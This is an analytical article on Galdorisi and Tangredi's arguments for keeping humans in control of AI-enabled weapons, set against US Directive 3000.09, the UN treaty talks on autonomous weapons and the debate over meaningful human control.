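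Their evidence is better on the rivals' ambitions than on human control. For the claim about Russia, they cite a 2018 *Forbes* article and a 2019 post on a US Army blog. They also quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 prediction that the leader in AI will rule the world, and a Center for Naval Analyses report on Russia's plans. For China, they quote a 2017 government plan to move AI technology between civilian and military uses. Both governments clearly wanted military AI, but these quotations don't show who would approve a shot. According to the Center for Naval Analyses, one Russian priority was managing information for decision-makers, which is close to what Galdorisi recommends for the US Navy. All of this evidence dates from 2021 or earlier.

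From this, Galdorisi and Tangredi conclude that the United States must put AI into its weapons faster, while showing the public that such weapons will "first do no harm." They developed the argument in *Algorithms of Armageddon* (2024), a book that shares its main title with the 2021 paper. They explain the basic technology, describe how Russia and China are using it, and then discuss autonomous weapons, arms races and the laws of war. In later chapters, they ask whether AI-enabled weapons could lead to a global war and raise the possibility that people will fail to control them. They call for a national dialogue, but they want it to focus on the military's need for the latest AI, and that focus assumes answers to much of what the public might want to discuss.

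The book also emphasizes a different threat from the 2021 paper, which used HAL to explain what the public fears. In his endorsement, Nevin Carr, a former chief of naval research, summarizes the book as claiming that the near-term danger comes from human opponents who will use AI to dominate Americans. A review of Galdorisi and Tangredi in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* opens with a similar claim, that militarized AI is "a tool for humans to control other humans."

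This is a more plausible danger than HAL, and it fits their account of governments that already use AI to control their own citizens. But the remedy for an enemy with better AI is to build more AI sooner, and that haste makes people more likely to lose control of their own weapons. Galdorisi and Tangredi accept both dangers, so they need to explain how much testing and supervision the United States should give up to stay ahead.

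The CIA journal's reviewer, an analyst identified as Ana P., doesn't press Galdorisi and Tangredi on this. Writing in March 2026, she praised the book's short history of AI, its storytelling and its call for a national conversation. She complained that it covers too much in too little space, so that some chapters feel "chaotic and disjointed," and that it neglects America's allies and the military's work with private industry. The comments the publisher selected for its own page are warmer. Paul Scharre, whose definition of autonomy Galdorisi and Tangredi use, calls the book a call to arms for using AI to make human warfighters more effective, not to replace them. A reviewer for *Surface Sitrep* took a harsher lesson from it, that free nations must fight fire with fire and constantly outdo the other side.

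Competition puts pressure on the commitment to human control. If a rival wins because its weapons fire without human approval, every American approval step will look like a handicap. Galdorisi and Tangredi answer that decision aids will make people fast enough to keep up. That may be true of a commander deciding whether to advance, or of operators who have watched a suspect for weeks, but not of a crew with seconds to defend its ship.

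They could add that removing people is not always an advantage. A rival that gives up supervision may lose planes and crews when its batteries shoot down its own aircraft. This is a good reason not to copy Russia or China blindly, but it would no longer hold if automated weapons came to make fewer such mistakes than people do. The moral reason for human control doesn't depend on what rivals do, but public acceptance might. Tangredi, at least, has moved away from the 2021 promise that operators will always be in the loop.

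## How his position compares with US policy and the autonomous weapons debate

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets US military policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. The department issued it in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. It doesn't ban any type of weapon or require an operator to approve each shot, so it allows more than Galdorisi suggests when he describes it as a policy that keeps humans in the loop.

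### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how clever the software is:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a model of aircraft does not.
- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
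- An **operator-supervised** weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop and supervised ones with a human on the loop. The match is only rough, because Galdorisi and Tangredi use "in the loop" to mean that a weapon must stop and wait before it fires. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't have to do this. It may find targets, point them out to the operator and choose the moment to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

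Weapons in all three categories must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon. It doesn't require manual control, and a commander can make those decisions well before the weapon finds a target. This flexibility makes the standard hard to enforce, because an official who thinks a weapon leaves people too small a role can't cite a required minimum.

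The testing requirements are more definite. Developers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Software changes after the initial operational tests require further testing. Operators need training and a display they can easily understand. The department aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," rather than demanding the lowest possible risk.

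### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. They check, among other things, whether the design leaves room for human judgment, how it accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets requires a new review.

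The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need." The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify Congress when it waives a review.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the review at all:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks
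- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment

The defensive exemptions turn Robert Work's argument about attacks at machine speed into policy, but with limits that his speech lacked. Someone must supervise the weapon, and it must be used for local defense. A weapon that destroyed a missile launcher on enemy territory before the launcher fired would probably not qualify, so it would need senior approval.

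The exemptions also cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. But the directive doesn't require the equipment to be unoccupied, so an automated battery that fires at crewed aircraft could qualify, despite the Patriot shootdowns. The exemption removes only the senior review. The battery would still need testing and would still have to allow appropriate human judgment.

### What changed in 2023

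The 2023 version of the directive changed little. Michael Horowitz, who led the update at the Pentagon and also co-authored the aircraft-identification experiments, called it "not a major policy change," according to Inside Defense. He told reporters that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, as Breaking Defense reported. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), an official article, also described the core as unchanged.

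DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the update added a working group to help with senior reviews. The updated directive also requires developers to follow the ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. Its definition of an autonomous weapon is nearly identical to the 2012 wording, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the directive first came out. "Human operator" became "operator," which the glossary defines as a person. Galdorisi wrote his articles under the older version, but the newer one is a fair comparison on who selects the target.

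### Where Galdorisi and the policy differ

Galdorisi presents the 2012 directive as keeping humans in the OODA loop. That is true in a weak sense, since a commander decides where and when to send a weapon. In 2017 he went further and wrote that the department had doctrine requiring humans in the loop for lethal systems, but the directive contains no such requirement. Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," and the Congressional Research Service notes that many news reports have wrongly described US policy as a ban.

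Galdorisi also quotes a sentence about "human input and ongoing verification." The phrase does not appear in the directive's 2023 text and would be a misleading summary of it. The directive calls for more operator input when a weapon can't complete an engagement within its limits. It uses "verification" to mean checking hardware and software, not having a person confirm a target.

The two also have different purposes. In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the U.S. Department of Defense says the directive aims to minimize failures that could lead to unintended engagements. A weapon that reliably hit what its commander intended could meet that aim without an operator approving the shot, but it would still violate Galdorisi's principle that a human should make the decision to kill.

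The difference is easiest to see in particular cases:

| Case | Galdorisi's position | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed patrol drone | A person on the loop is enough | Does not apply |
| Armed drone watching a suspect | An operator weighs the evidence before it fires | Semi-autonomous if an operator selects the suspect; needs testing but no senior review |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself under supervision | Breaks his rule unless he accepts an exception for defense | Autonomous; needs testing but no senior review |
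| Weapon that searches for a type of warship after launch | Breaks his rule | Autonomous; needs testing and senior review |

Galdorisi is stricter than US policy wherever a weapon fires. He also describes what the operator should see when deciding whether to strike, which the policy does not. The directive requires a display to show the system's status, how to turn functions on and off, and which actions are the operator's responsibility. A display could meet these requirements and still give the operator no reason to think the man on the screen is the intended target. Galdorisi's matrix would show those reasons, along with the risks of striking and of waiting.

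Unlike Galdorisi, the directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and requires tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat the system. The department could combine the two approaches by including the operator's display in those tests.

Neither guards against a patrol drone whose filter misses a ship, because the directive excludes unarmed vehicles and Galdorisi settles for light supervision.

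### An overdue update

The policy may soon change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered the secretary of defense on June 5, 2026, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Three days later, Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, but no new version had become public by early December.

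The definitions are one likely subject of the update. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favors a more limited revision. CSIS wants to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This could affect Galdorisi's proposed decision aid, which would leave the choice to a person but do much of the same work. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so a decision aid separate from any weapon might not have to pass its tests, even though the aid's mistakes could kill people. A broader definition would make those tests apply.

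Congress has mostly asked for information. The department must tell the defense committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and report every year through 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Some senators want more. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject, though the panel's approval doesn't make them law.

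Galdorisi mostly relies on engineers and military policy to keep the operator in control. These safeguards would be easier to undo than a statute, because a later administration can rewrite a directive and a software update can remove an approval step.

### The case for a treaty

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations have called for a preemptive ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many more states want a binding agreement, which could restrict these weapons without banning all of them.

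Le Poidevin (2026) reported in March that the group of experts had until September to agree on a non-binding text that could lead to negotiations. The group agreed on a text, and Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favor of moving to negotiations. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* quoted a Geneva philanthropic group that named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported that support had reached 98 states by the middle of the review conference in November.

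The conference ended on November 21 with a compromise, and Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported two very different views of it. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the talks, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate these weapons. Campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator because the states had not agreed to negotiate a legally binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) also regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weaker wording to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia. Both views can be right, since governments can now start drafting but the text may turn out to be voluntary.

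The best argument for a treaty is that one country's restraint protects only the people its own weapons might kill. Advocates also doubt that a machine can tell civilians from combatants or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and they ask who would answer for its mistakes. Galdorisi's rule addresses some of these concerns, but only for American weapons, by having an operator weigh the evidence and a known person approve the strike.

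A treaty might also ease the worry he and Tangredi have about Russia, because the United States would have less reason to drop human approval if its rivals were bound to keep it. But compliance would be hard to check. Two drones could differ only in a software setting that makes one wait for permission, and an inspector looking at the aircraft couldn't tell which was which. Galdorisi's case for better design doesn't settle whether a treaty is worth having despite this problem.

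The US government opposes a ban partly on humanitarian grounds. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that automated identification, tracking and engagement can make strikes on military targets more accurate and less harmful to civilians. This argument also challenges Galdorisi's position, because if a weapon made fewer mistakes alone than with an operator, his rule would get innocent people killed. But better identification and tracking would help an operator too, so much of the government's argument also supports augmented intelligence.

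### Meaningful human control

Many advocates of new rules want "meaningful human control." This usually means that the person who approves a strike must also know enough about the situation, have enough time to think, and be able to stop the weapon.

The standard's main advantage is that it rules out approval given without judgment. An operator who gives in to automation bias may be in the loop but would not meet the standard.

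Galdorisi partly meets this demand, because his matrix would give the operator relevant information and he wants machines that can explain what they are doing. But he sets no minimum time for a decision, no limit on how many targets one person may handle, and no requirement for evidence from outside the system. An operator could satisfy his rule by clicking through the matrix without studying it. His position is therefore stricter than US policy about when a person must decide, but less strict than meaningful human control about the quality of that decision.

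However, "meaningful" could become as open to interpretation as "appropriate." Governments that disagree about a weapon could all endorse the word without changing what they do. The standard would need measurable limits on how long a weapon may search, how large an area it may cover and what it may attack. Directive 3000.09 already refers to time and area, but it leaves the limits to the commander's intentions.

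### Judgment before launch

Defenders of current policy object that "loop" language misplaces the human decision. A person can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the weapon, the area, the hours and the kind of target. Under the "in the loop" standard, that planning doesn't count, but pressing a button without thinking does.

Their strongest example is a weapon that has lost contact with its operator. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to attack enemy warships in a stretch of ocean, and the enemy jams its radio. Under Galdorisi's rule, the drone can't fire, so jamming alone stops the attack. The directive would let it attack if the department had approved it for such missions and the commander had set suitable limits. An armed drone that flew back to regain contact, as Galdorisi's patrol drone does, might lose its only chance to attack.

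He could soften the rule by letting the drone attack a particular ship that an operator had selected before the jamming began. The directive would treat that as semi-autonomous, and a human would still have chosen the target. This exception would not cover a drone that has to search for any ship of a given type.

Judgment before launch is more useful when the commander can predict what the weapon will encounter. That prediction may be good for ten minutes over empty ocean with an enemy squadron nearby, but it will be poor for a whole day over a busy strait, where ferries and fishing boats come and go. An operator who still had a working video link could see a ferry arrive and call off the attack. Galdorisi's rule preserves this chance to intervene after launch, which planning alone cannot provide.

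Large numbers of drones create a similar problem even when the radio works. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of uncrewed systems across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly. If an operator needs one minute to read Galdorisi's matrix, that operator will need an hour when sixty drones find targets at the same time. The command could assign more operators, but it would lose some of the staff savings with which Galdorisi begins his argument. It could also let one operator approve a formation of targets at once, as the directive already allows.
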